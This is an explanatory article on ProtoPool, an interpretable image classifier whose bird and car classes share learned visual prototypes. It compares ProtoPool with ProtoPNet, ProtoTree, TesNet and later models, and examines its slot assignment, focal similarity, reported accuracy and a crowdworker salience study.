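# ProtoPool: an image classifier that learns which visual prototypes its classes share

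## Prototype networks before ProtoPool

ProtoPool is a neural network that classifies images and explains each decision by pointing to parts of the image that resemble prototypes. A prototype is a learned vector that stands for a small image region, such as a striped wing, and users see it as a patch from a training photograph. Several earlier networks also explain their decisions this way. In ProtoPool, all classes draw on one set of prototypes, and the network learns during training which classes share which prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model and appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2022.

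Dawid Rymarczyk is the first author. Bartosz Zieliński, the last author, is a leader of this line of research at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The other four authors also worked there, Łukasz Struski, Michał Górszczak and Jacek Tabor in mathematics and computer science and Koryna Lewandowska in applied psychology. Zieliński came to the subject from medical imaging. His master's thesis (Jagiellonian University, 2007) and doctorate (Polish Academy of Sciences, 2012) were both on detecting joint damage in hand X-rays. In 2022 he received his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, from Wrocław University of Science and Technology for work on explainable machine learning in biomedicine. When he gave his talk *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part* in March 2023, he was an associate professor at Jagiellonian University, led a team at the research centre IDEAS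 NCBR and worked as a computer vision expert at the company Ardigen.

His stated reason for wanting networks that interpret their own predictions is trust. He is principal investigator of a grant from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), and its summary, NCN's *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations*, describes the problem of how to present a model's decisions to users such as physicians so that they trust the results. In the joint ProtoPool paper, Rymarczyk and colleagues argue against "post hoc" methods, which leave the network unchanged and build a second procedure to explain its output, often with a heat map of important pixels. They grant that this is easy to do because nobody has to redesign the network, but they regard the explanations as liable to be biased and unreliable. A prototype network avoids the gap between decision and explanation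 because it computes its class scores from the same comparisons it shows the user.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

All of this work builds on ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network", which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That*, a 2018 preprint presented at NeurIPS in 2019. They tested it on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. ProtoPool was later tested on both. The classes in each collection differ in details, such as a wing bar or the shape of a tailgate, which suits a method built on parts.

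Take a photograph of a bird, 224 pixels on each side. The backbone, a convolutional network with earlier training on general photographs, turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a patch vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes the image around that location. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the distance between a prototype $p$ and every patch vector $z$ in the grid, and converts each distance into a similarity:

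$$s(z,p) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2}\right)$$

The score rises as the distance shrinks. With natural logarithms, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.4, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula above is simplified. Chen and colleagues use $\log\big((d^2+1)/(d^2+\varepsilon)\big)$, where $d$ is the distance and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when a patch vector and a prototype coincide.

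Each prototype now has 49 similarities for this photograph, and ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. This number, the prototype's activation, measures how strongly the feature is present, wherever it is in the image. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head had an activation of 3.954, while the prototype for the head of the similar Brewer's sparrow had an activation of 1.447.

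A linear layer then multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a head prototype of that species and 4.392 on a wing prototype. The woodpecker score is the weighted sum of these and the species' other prototype scores, so a user can see how much each prototype contributed.

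Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes change while the linear layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The training objective adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The first rewards the network when each training image contains at least one patch vector close to a prototype of the right class. The second, called the separation cost, rewards it when an image's patch vectors stay far from the prototypes of all other classes. The separation cost causes much of the trouble that ProtoPool later tried to fix.

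After training, a prototype is only a list of numbers. The next stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own class, so that it corresponds to a specific place in a specific photograph. To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of that photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values. The explanation "this looks like that" then consists of a crop from the new image beside a crop from the training set, with the similarity between them. Moving the prototypes could change some predictions, but Chen and colleagues proved that a prediction stays the same if the moves are small enough and the two best class scores are far enough apart.

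In the last stage only the weights of the linear layer change, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 values towards zero.

This openness reduced accuracy only slightly by the standards of the time. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet reached 79.2 per cent accuracy with a ResNet-34 backbone, against 82.3 per cent for the same backbone without prototypes. With the older VGG-19 backbone, it was more accurate than the plain network, at 78.0 per cent against 75.1 per cent. The largest loss across six backbones was 3.5 percentage points.

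*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by construction, but the third depends on training, so someone has to inspect the prototypes to check it. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) inspected the prototypes of a related network they had built, and reported in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* that it was not always clear why the model rated a patch as highly similar to a prototype. The match could rest on colour or shape, and viewing the two image patches together does not show which.

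### What separate prototypes cost

Chen and colleagues gave every class its own ten prototypes. The total is 2,000 for the birds and 1,960 for the cars, and it grows in proportion to the number of classes. According to Nauta and colleagues, a user has to analyse all 2,000 prototypes to understand a single bird prediction. Ten are enough to see why the woodpecker score is high, but checking that it is higher than the other 199 scores takes all 2,000. TesNet, which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (2021), also kept separate prototypes for each class. It made those within a class orthogonal to one another so that they would capture different features.

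Many of the 2,000 prototypes also represent the same visual feature as another prototype. The Prothonotary Warbler and the Wilson Warbler are both mainly yellow, as Rymarczyk and colleagues point out, but ProtoPNet can't store "yellow feathers" once and use it for both. The separation cost makes this worse. If each warbler had a good yellow-feather prototype, photographs of one species would strongly activate the other's prototype, which the separation cost penalises. Chen and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted each prototype to be characteristic of only one class, but it can also leave two vectors for the same visible feature far apart. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) showed such pairs, including two prototypes that both depict a car's fender, and argued that these distances make the predictions unstable.

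Some prototypes do not depict the object. Chen and colleagues noticed that a prototype usually showed background when its nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes, and they removed such prototypes automatically. In the ProtoPShare experiments, this pruning could remove at most 30 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes, even at more aggressive settings.

### ProtoTree and deciding from absence

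Two groups tried to reduce the number of prototypes by letting classes share them, and both published in 2021 after preprints in late 2020. Nauta and colleagues arranged the prototypes in a binary decision tree, ProtoTree, with one prototype at each branching point. The network finds the patch vector nearest to the prototype, at distance $d$, and sends the image right with probability $e^{-d}$ and otherwise left, so right means that the feature is present and left that it is absent. Each leaf at the bottom holds a probability for every class, and during training all leaves contribute to the answer, weighted by the probability of reaching them. After training, a user can replace the probabilities at the branching points with yes-or-no decisions, which lowered accuracy on the birds only from 82.20 to 82.07 per cent.

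A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes, but only about 202 remained for the 200 species after Nauta and colleagues cut off the branches whose leaves favoured no class. Classifying a bird uses about eight of them on average and never more than nine. The tree also beat ProtoPNet's 79.2 per cent accuracy on the birds, though the comparison somewhat favours the tree because its backbone was larger and had been trained on photographs of plants and animals. On the cars, where the backbone had only general training, the lead was half a percentage point. The trees could still rely on background, and one used a green leaf to tell a Gray Catbird from a Black Tern. Nauta and colleagues see some value in this because the tree at least exposes the bias.

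Rymarczyk and colleagues object to the left turns, which rely on a prototype being absent. They distinguish positive reasoning, which chooses a class because its prototypes are present, from negative reasoning, which chooses a class because other prototypes are absent. Their example is a model that predicts "sparrow" because the image contains no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, a description that also fits many other birds. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they add that ruling out features takes longer as the number of categories grows, and that a completely new kind of object is more likely to end up in the wrong category.

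Nauta and colleagues count the same property as a strength. In their example, the tree recognises a Scarlet Tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. People do describe birds this way, and allowing it reduces the number of prototypes. The sparrow example is also more extreme than most paths in a tree. Only one path in a binary tree turns left at every node, so at most one leaf per tree can rest on absences alone. A path with one presence and seven absences is more realistic, though it would still explain little.

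ProtoPNet also uses some negative reasoning, since its −0.5 weights let a prototype of one species count against all the others. Chen and colleagues pushed those weights towards zero so that the model would rely less on such reasoning.

### ProtoPShare and merging after training

Rymarczyk, Struski, Tabor and Zieliński, four of the six authors of ProtoPool, had first tried to repair ProtoPNet without a tree. Their ProtoPShare starts from a fully trained ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes step by step. Since prototypes for the same feature may lie far apart as vectors, distance is a poor guide to which ones to merge. The authors compare behaviour instead. For two prototypes $p$ and $\tilde p$, they take the activations $g(x,p)$ and $g(x,\tilde p)$ on every training image $x$ and compute

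$$\frac{1}{\sum_x \big(g(x,p)-g(x,\tilde p)\big)^2}$$

which is large when the two rise and fall together across the training set. For each of the most similar pairs, ProtoPShare deletes one prototype, hands the survivor to the class that lost its own, and adds the two sets of weights. A short round of further training follows before the next merge. In one case eighteen prototypes from seventeen classes collapsed into a single one, which depicts a belly brighter than the wings. The shared prototypes also show which classes resemble each other: the Audi S5 coupé has four in common with the Audi S5 convertible and none with an Acura saloon.

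ProtoPShare takes longer to train than ProtoPNet, because it needs a complete ProtoPNet before it can start merging prototypes. It is also less accurate. In the ProtoPool paper's comparison with a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPShare reaches 74.7 per cent accuracy with 400 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reaches 79.5 per cent with 1,655.

In the ProtoPShare paper, Rymarczyk and colleagues also tried skipping the first phase and sharing a small number of prototypes from the start, but this worked badly. A network trained with 400 shared prototypes reached 68.3 per cent accuracy on the birds, compared with 72.6 per cent for a ProtoPNet with two separate prototypes per class. With a DenseNet-121 backbone and 1,000 prototypes, sharing from the start gave 37.6 per cent, about half of what merging achieved. The explanations were also worse, because every prototype belonged to every class and nobody could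 tell which few identified a bird as a sparrow.

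## How ProtoPool assigns shared prototypes to classes

ProtoPool starts with one common set of prototypes. It gives each class a small number of slots, and training determines which prototypes fill them.

### The pool and its slots

The classes share a set of prototypes called the pool, which holds 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species and 195 for the 196 car models. Each class has ten slots, and any prototype in the pool can fill any slot. Rymarczyk and colleagues illustrate this with four prototypes and two classes, the Prothonotary Warbler and the Wilson Warbler, which have three slots each. One prototype fills a slot only for the Prothonotary Warbler, another only for the Wilson Warbler, and the other two fill slots for both. Four prototypes are therefore enough to describe each species by three features, where ProtoPNet would need six.

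During training, a slot is not yet tied to one prototype. It is a probability distribution $q$ over the pool, a list of numbers that add up to 1, with one number for each prototype. At first every prototype has a probability of about 0.005, or one in 200. By the end, one prototype should have a probability close to 1. The score of slot $k$ for an image is the average of all prototype activations, weighted by these probabilities:

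$$g_k = \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_k^i \, g_{p_i}$$

Here $M$ is the size of the pool and $g_{p_i}$ is the activation of prototype $i$. ProtoPool also changes the activation formula, but the assignment works the same way with ProtoPNet's formula.

A linear layer turns the slot scores into class scores. Its weights start at 1 between a class and its own slots and at 0 everywhere else, whereas ProtoPNet started those other weights at −0.5. The zeros make the reasoning positive, because other classes' slots don't lower a class's score. The last stage of training can change the zeros, though a small penalty on large weights discourages this. In one explanation for classifying a photograph as a Ford Freestar minivan, a slot with a score of 4.08 and a final weight of 0.89 contributes 3.63 to a class score of 21.64.

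### From a soft choice to a hard one

Neural networks learn by gradients: training works out how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly, then adjusts the numbers accordingly. Picking one prototype from a list gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in the numbers nearly always leaves the pick the same. The usual remedy is the softmax function, which turns a list of raw values $w$ into probabilities:

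$$q^i = \frac{\exp(w^i/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(w^m/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the probabilities are on one prototype. For example, if a slot has raw values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 for a pool of four prototypes, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16, so the slot is a blend of all four. A temperature of 0.1 gives about 0.993, 0.007, 0 and 0, so the slot is almost entirely the first prototype.

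Suppose the four prototypes have activations of 2, 4, 1 and 1 in an image of the right class. The second prototype would suit this slot better than the first. The gradient of the slot score with respect to a raw value $w^i$ is $q^i(g_{p_i}-g_k)/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, the slot score is 2.20 and the gradient is 0.47 for the second prototype and −0.09 for the first, so training shifts the slot's probability towards the second. At a temperature of 0.01, the second prototype's probability is around $10^{-22}$ and its gradient is practically zero, so the slot stays with the first prototype however well the second matches the images.

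Rymarczyk and colleagues report that a hard assignment from the start did not work because it hindered changes of assignment during training. When they kept the assignment soft throughout, with an ordinary softmax, the prototypes usually converged to a single point. This happened even with more weight on the separation cost, the term that pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes. A likely reason is that this term depends on which prototypes belong to which class, and in a soft assignment every class has a share in every prototype. ProtoPool therefore begins with a soft assignment, so that the training terms can roughly organise the prototypes, and hardens it as training goes on.

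ProtoPool uses Gumbel-Softmax for this, a method Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for networks that have to draw random samples from a list of options. It adds a random number $\eta_i$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), to each raw value before the softmax. The standard version divides the sum by the temperature, giving $(w^i+\eta_i)/\tau$. Lowering the temperature brings each draw closer to selecting a single option, but which option that is remains random. In the example above, the first prototype would get the largest value in 43 per cent of draws at any temperature, even 0.001.

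That suits Jang and colleagues, who want samples, but ProtoPool needs each slot to settle on one prototype. It therefore divides only the raw value by the temperature, using $w^i/\tau+\eta_i$. This formula appears in the paper's supplement, while the main text prints the standard one. As the temperature falls, the differences between the scaled raw values grow while the noise stays the same size, so the noise has less effect on which prototype wins. At a temperature of 0.1, the first prototype now wins 99.3 per cent of draws.

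How long the soft phase lasts is less clear. According to the supplement, the temperature starts at 1 and falls to 0.001 over 30 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The formula printed beside this statement is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3.4\cdot 10^4 \cdot \text{epoch}}}$$

for the first 30 epochs and 0.001 afterwards. It has no value at epoch 0, gives 0.0054 at epoch 1 and reaches 0.0010 at epoch 29. So nearly the whole drop happens in a single epoch. At 0.0054, a lead of only 0.025 in raw value makes one prototype a hundred times as probable as another, leaving the noise aside. Either the soft phase is very short, or the raw values stay extremely close together for a while, or the formula differs from what the authors ran. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPool*, the guide to their published code, set the length of the schedule to 30 epochs in the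 training commands but give no temperatures, so the commands don't settle the matter. The authors do warn that the temperature and the way it falls need a careful search.

### Keeping a class's slots different

Nothing so far prevents one prototype from filling all ten slots of a class. If yellow feathers are the best evidence for a warbler, each slot gains by moving towards the yellow-feather prototype. ProtoPool therefore adds a penalty, the orthogonality loss, for every pair of slots in the same class:

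$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \sum_{i<j}^{K} \frac{\langle q_i, q_j\rangle}{\lVert q_i\rVert_2\,\lVert q_j\rVert_2}$$

Each term is the cosine similarity of two distributions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no prototype in common. If a second slot has the same raw values as the slot in the earlier example, but with the first two swapped, the similarity is 0.91 at a temperature of 1, because both distributions are blends of the same four prototypes. At a temperature of 0.1, it is 0.013. The penalty is therefore lower when distributions are sharp as well as different. It compares slots only within a class, so two species can still share a prototype without being penalised.

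The paper's ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, shows how much the two mechanisms depend on each other:

| Version | Birds, accuracy (%) | Cars, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| Softmax in place of Gumbel-Softmax | 80.3 | 64.5 |
| Without either | 65.1 | 30.8 |

On the cars dataset, removing the orthogonality loss lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and removing Gumbel-Softmax lowers it by 24.4, but removing both lowers it by 58.1, more than twice the sum. Each mechanism evidently compensates in part when the other is missing. In the full model, nearly all assignment probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, whereas without one of the two mechanisms the assignments look random or tend towards the same prototype in every slot.

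Rymarczyk and colleagues suggest that removing Gumbel-Softmax hurts performance more on cars than on birds because car models resemble one another less than bird species do. The backbones may also have contributed, since the bird network had earlier training on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, while the car network had only general training.

### What "fully differentiable" covers

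The paper's abstract criticises the multi-step optimisation of earlier models and presents a "fully differentiable assignment" that simplifies training. ProtoPool learns this assignment by gradient descent, together with the prototypes. Unlike ProtoPShare, it does not need a trained ProtoPNet to start from. It also needs no pruning afterwards, but its training still has four stages.

1. In a warm-up of ten epochs, the backbone stays frozen while the pool, the slots and a small added layer learn.
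2. In joint training, the backbone learns too, at a much lower rate, until twelve epochs pass without improvement.
3. Projection ties the prototypes to patches from the training images.
4. The last linear layer trains alone for 15 epochs.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe ProtoPool's procedure as the same multistep process as ProtoPNet's. ProtoPool also keeps the two extra terms in ProtoPNet's objective and adds the orthogonality loss. The claim is therefore accurate for the assignment but not for training as a whole.

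During projection, ProtoPNet searched only the images of the prototype's own class, whereas ProtoPool searches those of every class that uses the prototype. The patch that explains a Wilson Warbler may therefore come from a photograph of a Prothonotary Warbler. Because ProtoPool has so few prototypes, moving each one could have reduced accuracy more than in ProtoPNet, so the authors measured accuracy before and after projection. With a ResNet-34 backbone, it fell from 80.8 to 80.3 per cent on the birds and rose from 89.1 to 89.3 per cent on the cars. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in any of the five comparisons.

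For testing, ProtoPool makes the assignment fully hard by setting every probability above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. Since the probabilities in a slot add up to 1, a slot can keep at most one prototype, and it ends up empty if no probability exceeds 0.5. Each class therefore has at most ten prototypes, one per slot.

### Accuracy with a tenth of the prototypes

The paper's other main claim is state-of-the-art accuracy with far fewer prototypes. ProtoPool uses about 200, while ProtoPNet starts with about 2,000. Whether the accuracy claim holds depends on the comparison. The table gives the 2022 results by backbone, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

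| Data and backbone | ProtoPool | ProtoTree | ProtoPShare | ProtoPNet | TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 80.3 (202) | – | 74.7 (400) | 79.5 (1,655) | 82.7 (2,000) |
| Birds, ResNet-152 | 81.5 (202) | – | 73.6 (1,000) | 78.6 (1,734) | 82.8 (2,000) |
| Birds, ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist | 85.5 (202) | 82.2 (202) | – | – | – |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 73.6 (202) | – | 74.7 (600) | 79.2 (1,476) | 84.8 (2,000) |
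| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 80.3 (202) | – | 76.5 (600) | 79.9 (1,527) | 84.6 (2,000) |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 89.3 (195) | – | 86.4 (480) | 86.1 (1,960) | 92.6 (1,960) |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 88.9 (195) | 86.6 (195) | – | – | – |
| Cars, DenseNet-121 | 86.4 (202) | – | 84.8 (980) | 86.8 (2,000) | 92.0 (2,000) |

The comparison with ProtoTree is the best controlled, because both models had the same backbone and number of prototypes. ProtoPool scored 3.3 points higher on the birds and 2.3 points higher on the cars. It also matched or beat ProtoPNet on most backbones while using about an eighth as many prototypes.

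TesNet was more accurate on every backbone that both models used. Rymarczyk and colleagues still credit ProtoPool with the highest accuracy on the birds, but they base this on its 85.5 per cent with the iNaturalist backbone, for which they report no TesNet result. On DenseNet-121, ProtoPool was the least accurate of the four models tested, 11.2 points behind TesNet. The evidence supports the narrower claim that ProtoPool was the most accurate model with around 200 prototypes. In 2022, users who wanted the highest accuracy still needed ten times as many.

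A larger pool doesn't close the gap, because accuracy levels off at around 200 prototypes and ten slots per class. The authors have no clear explanation, but they suspect that the prototypes become entangled with one another, and suggest making them orthogonal as TesNet does. They acknowledge that this plateau prevents users from trading interpretability for more accuracy. Both datasets have about 200 classes, so these experiments can't show whether the useful pool size depends on the number of classes.

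### How many classes share a prototype

Some shared prototypes are easy to recognise. One in the car model depicts a convex tailgate and serves nine classes, mostly luxury cars but also the Fiat 500. Rymarczyk and colleagues trained the car model five times with a ResNet-50 backbone and counted the classes that use each prototype. They report a mean of 2.73 classes per prototype. They also write that most prototypes serve five classes and that some serve more than thirty.

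The mean of 2.73 classes per prototype is hard to reconcile with the network's design, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The 196 classes have ten slots each, or 1,960 in total. If every slot held a prototype and no class used the same one twice, each of the 195 prototypes would serve about ten classes. A mean of 2.73 implies only about 530 class-prototype pairs, or fewer than three different prototypes per class on average.

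Empty slots and repeated prototypes seem unlikely to account for the difference, because about seven slots in ten would have to be empty or repeated, yet accuracy keeps rising up to ten slots. The Ford Freestar example also suggests that more slots are in use. Its three displayed contributions add up to 9.93 of the total 21.64, so if they are the largest, at least four more slots must supply the rest. The mean of 2.73 is therefore a poor guide to how much the classes share.

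The authors ran the model five times to test whether the similarity between two classes holds from run to run. The counts of shared prototypes have nearly the same distribution each time, but different pairs of classes could share prototypes in each run and still produce the same counts. A graph of five car classes gives more direct evidence. It shows the average number of prototypes each pair shares over the five runs, with a link between SUVs and saloons and no shared prototypes between a Rolls-Royce and a BMW. The authors describe such graphs as consistent between runs.

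### Accuracy and scale in 2026

Rymarczyk and Zieliński, who co-wrote the ProtoPool paper, have since worked on ProtoQuant (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), a model that moves away from several of ProtoPool's choices. *ProtoQuant* lists three weaknesses of earlier prototype networks. Many need their backbone retrained, which takes a lot of computation. Their prototypes can respond very differently after a slight change to the image. They have also performed poorly on ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers with everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The ProtoPool paper covers only the bird and car datasets.

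ProtoQuant leaves the backbone unchanged. It first learns a set of prototypes that approximate the backbone's patch vectors, without using the class labels. A linear layer with no negative weights then learns which prototypes count towards which class, so classes can still share them. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoQuant reaches 77.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.9 per cent for the same backbone without prototypes. With the newer and larger ConvNeXt-Large, it reaches 82.9 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent without prototypes.

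On the birds and cars, ProtoQuant reaches 87.6 and 92.6 per cent with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, well above ProtoPool's 85.5 and 88.9. Much of this gain comes from the backbone. With ResNet-50, ProtoQuant scores 82.5 and 88.2, below ProtoPool on both, although ProtoPool had the advantage of iNaturalist training on the birds. (Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool at 91.6 on the cars, but in the original paper that is the result of five networks combined.)

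After this change, the pool was no longer small. As a rule of thumb, ProtoQuant starts with ten prototypes per class, which would again mean 2,000 for the birds. When Janusz and colleagues restricted each bird species to its ten most important prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 67.2 per cent, and they had to fine-tune the model to raise it to 86.1.

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) criticise the complexity of training and single out ProtoPool for making the objective more complicated. Their network, OPAL, trains in a single stage with only the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. It can do so because its prototypes are fixed in advance, at right angles to one another, and only the backbone and one added layer learn to match them. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it reaches 85.6 per cent accuracy on the birds and 90.3 per cent on the cars.

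These leads over ProtoPool are small, and the leading models again use a newer backbone. With ResNet-50, OPAL reaches 84.3 per cent on the cars, 4.6 points below ProtoPool's 2022 result. Differences in training also make it risky to compare scores across papers. For example, the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny reaches 84.2 per cent on the birds in the OPAL experiments and 88.4 in the ProtoQuant ones. ProtoPool looks weaker on datasets that were not in its original paper. Carretero and colleagues list it at 71.7 per cent on 120 dog breeds, compared with 86.9 for OPAL, and at 80.8 on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, compared with 92.8 for OPAL.

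OPAL keeps its training simple by not sharing prototypes between classes. Each class has five of its own, for a total of 1,000 on the bird dataset. Carretero and colleagues name controlled sharing as future work.

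## Focal similarity and whether the prototypes are more salient

ProtoPool's other new component, focal similarity, changes how the network combines each prototype's similarities to the patches of an image into one activation. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. Rymarczyk and colleagues see two problems with this. First, a prototype that resembles every part of a photograph, as open sky might, gets as high an activation as one that matches a single striking detail, so prototypes can end up representing the background. Second, only the best-matching patch in each image passes a gradient back to the backbone.

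### Maximum minus mean

Focal similarity subtracts the average similarity over the image from the highest:

$$g_p = \max_{z} s(z,p) - \frac{1}{49}\sum_{z} s(z,p)$$

Some text versions of the paper print a second maximum instead of the mean in the formula, which would make every activation zero. The surrounding text and the supplement both describe an average, and Schlinge and colleagues also use the mean in the formula. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) points out that focal similarity works with any similarity measure, because it only changes how the network pools the 49 values.

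Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 6 on one patch and 0.4 on each of the other 48. The mean is 0.51, so the activation is 5.49. If the similarity is 6 on every patch, the mean is also 6 and the activation is 0, whereas the maximum alone would be 6 in both cases. Rymarczyk and colleagues show a real prototype, for black and white striped wings, with a highest similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52.

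The subtraction also changes training. With the maximum alone, the activation's gradient is 1 for the best patch's similarity and 0 for the others. With focal similarity, it is 48/49 for the best patch and −1/49 for each of the others. When training raises an activation in an image of the right class, it pulls the best patch towards the prototype and pushes the other 48 away. The 49 gradients sum to zero, so making every patch more similar to the prototype by the same amount doesn't raise the activation. The authors chose the mean over the median because, with a median, only two patches would receive a gradient.

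The gradient now reaches every patch, but it doesn't move them all equally. ProtoPNet's similarity formula is steep close to the prototype and nearly flat far away, so training pushes a patch vector with a similarity of 4 about 30 times as hard as one with a similarity of 0.4. This mainly suppresses patches that closely resemble the best match and barely affects clearly different regions.

Rymarczyk and colleagues compared similarity values over 1,000 images and found that their distribution has one peak with the maximum alone and two with focal similarity. The authors interpret this to mean that, with focal similarity, prototypes respond strongly in a few places and hardly at all elsewhere.

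### Yellow plumage and twigs

The formula relies on useful features being small, which is not always true. In a close-up of a warbler, for example, yellow plumage might cover 30 of the 49 patches, each with a similarity of 5, while the rest have 0.4. The mean is then 3.22, so the activation is only 1.78. If the same bird is farther away and its plumage covers five patches, the activation is 4.13. The feature is equally present in both photographs, but the activation more than doubles when the bird appears smaller. This could matter because ProtoPool uses the same cropped bird photographs as ProtoPNet, in which the bird takes up much of the frame.

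Real similarities are less uniform, since a patch vector describes more than colour and a yellow belly differs from a yellow back. The paper shows that ProtoPool did learn prototypes of this kind, including some for the yellow feathers that two warblers share and one for the red feathers of the Scarlet Tanager. The penalty evidently doesn't rule such features out, though it may favour smaller ones. Features that occur twice, such as headlights, lose little, since two patches with a similarity of 6 still give an activation of 5.37.

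Focal similarity discourages prototypes for sky or water, but not for small background details such as twigs and leaves. If a prototype matches a twig in one patch with a similarity of 6 and the rest of the image with 0.4, its activation is 5.49, the same as for a distinctive wing. The formula does not depend on where the bird is. Schlinge and colleagues later found more background overlap in ProtoPool than in the other models they tested.

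Because focal similarity subtracts similarities, it may look like negative reasoning, which ProtoPool is meant to avoid. Rymarczyk and colleagues reply that negative reasoning would identify a goat by its lack of wings, while focal similarity would identify it by its goatee, a salient feature that usually occurs once. The distinction is fair, but the activation now depends partly on the feature being absent from the rest of the image. A user who sees two matching crops and the activation can't tell how much the rest of the image lowered it.

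Removing focal similarity barely changes accuracy, which falls from 85.5 to 85.3 per cent on the birds and from 88.9 to 88.8 per cent on the cars. Its value therefore depends on whether it improves the explanations.

### The salience ratings

To test this, Rymarczyk and colleagues recruited 40 workers with "master" status on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 60 training photographs, each beside a copy overlaid with a prototype's activation map. They answered the question "How salient is the feature pointed out by the AI system?" on a scale from 1 (least salient) to 5 (most salient).

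The images came from three models: ProtoPool, ProtoPool without focal similarity, and ProtoTree. Each worker rated ten images per model from each of the two datasets, in random order and without knowing which model produced each one. This gave 2,400 ratings, 800 per model. The paper reports only the overall means, but the supplement lists how often each score occurred, so the means for birds and cars can be calculated separately.

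| Model | Birds | Cars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 3.86 | 3.47 | 3.66 |
| ProtoTree | 2.50 | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| ProtoPool without focal similarity | 2.86 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Focal similarity raised the mean rating by one point on the birds and by 0.6 on the cars. On the birds, it also reduced the share of ratings that were 1 from a quarter to less than 1%. ProtoPool's lead over ProtoTree was 1.36 points on the birds and 0.24 on the cars.

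The supplement lists "confidence intervals" of 3.66 ± 2.00 for ProtoPool, 2.87 ± 2.68 for ProtoTree and 2.85 ± 2.63 for ProtoPool without focal similarity. The ± values match about two standard deviations of the individual ratings, so they describe how much the ratings vary, not how uncertain the means are. Real confidence intervals this wide would overlap too much for the study to support any conclusion. The uncertainty of ProtoPool's mean would be only about ±0.07 if all 800 ratings were independent. Each worker gave 20 ratings, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger, but probably not large enough to explain the gap of 0.8 between ProtoPool and the other two.

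The authors also ran Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether one set of scores tends to rank above another. The p-values were 2.78 × 10⁻¹² against ProtoPool without focal similarity and 1.16 × 10⁻¹¹ against ProtoTree. Tests on the individual ratings would give p-values below 10⁻³⁰, so the authors probably averaged the ratings first, perhaps by worker. That would be sounder, since it doesn't treat one person's ratings as independent.

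The two versions of ProtoPool have the same architecture except for the similarity function, so comparing them gives good evidence that focal similarity makes the highlighted features stand out more. The comparison with ProtoTree is harder to interpret because ProtoTree differs from ProtoPool in many other ways.

However, the workers rated something close to what focal similarity rewards in training. A feature stands out more when the activation map has one bright spot than when it lights up half the photograph, whatever the spot contains, so even a twig could earn a 5. The workers did not have to say what the feature was, whether it belonged to the bird or which class the network would choose. The study therefore doesn't test whether people understand the model or can predict its decisions.

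### Whether the highlighted region explains the activation

A region can stand out without being the whole reason for an activation. The backbone computes each patch vector from a much larger area of the photograph than its own grid cell, because convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring positions. Pixels outside the highlighted region can therefore affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues call this spatial misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023; presented at AAAI 2024). Four of the six, including Rymarczyk and Zieliński, also co-wrote the ProtoPool paper.

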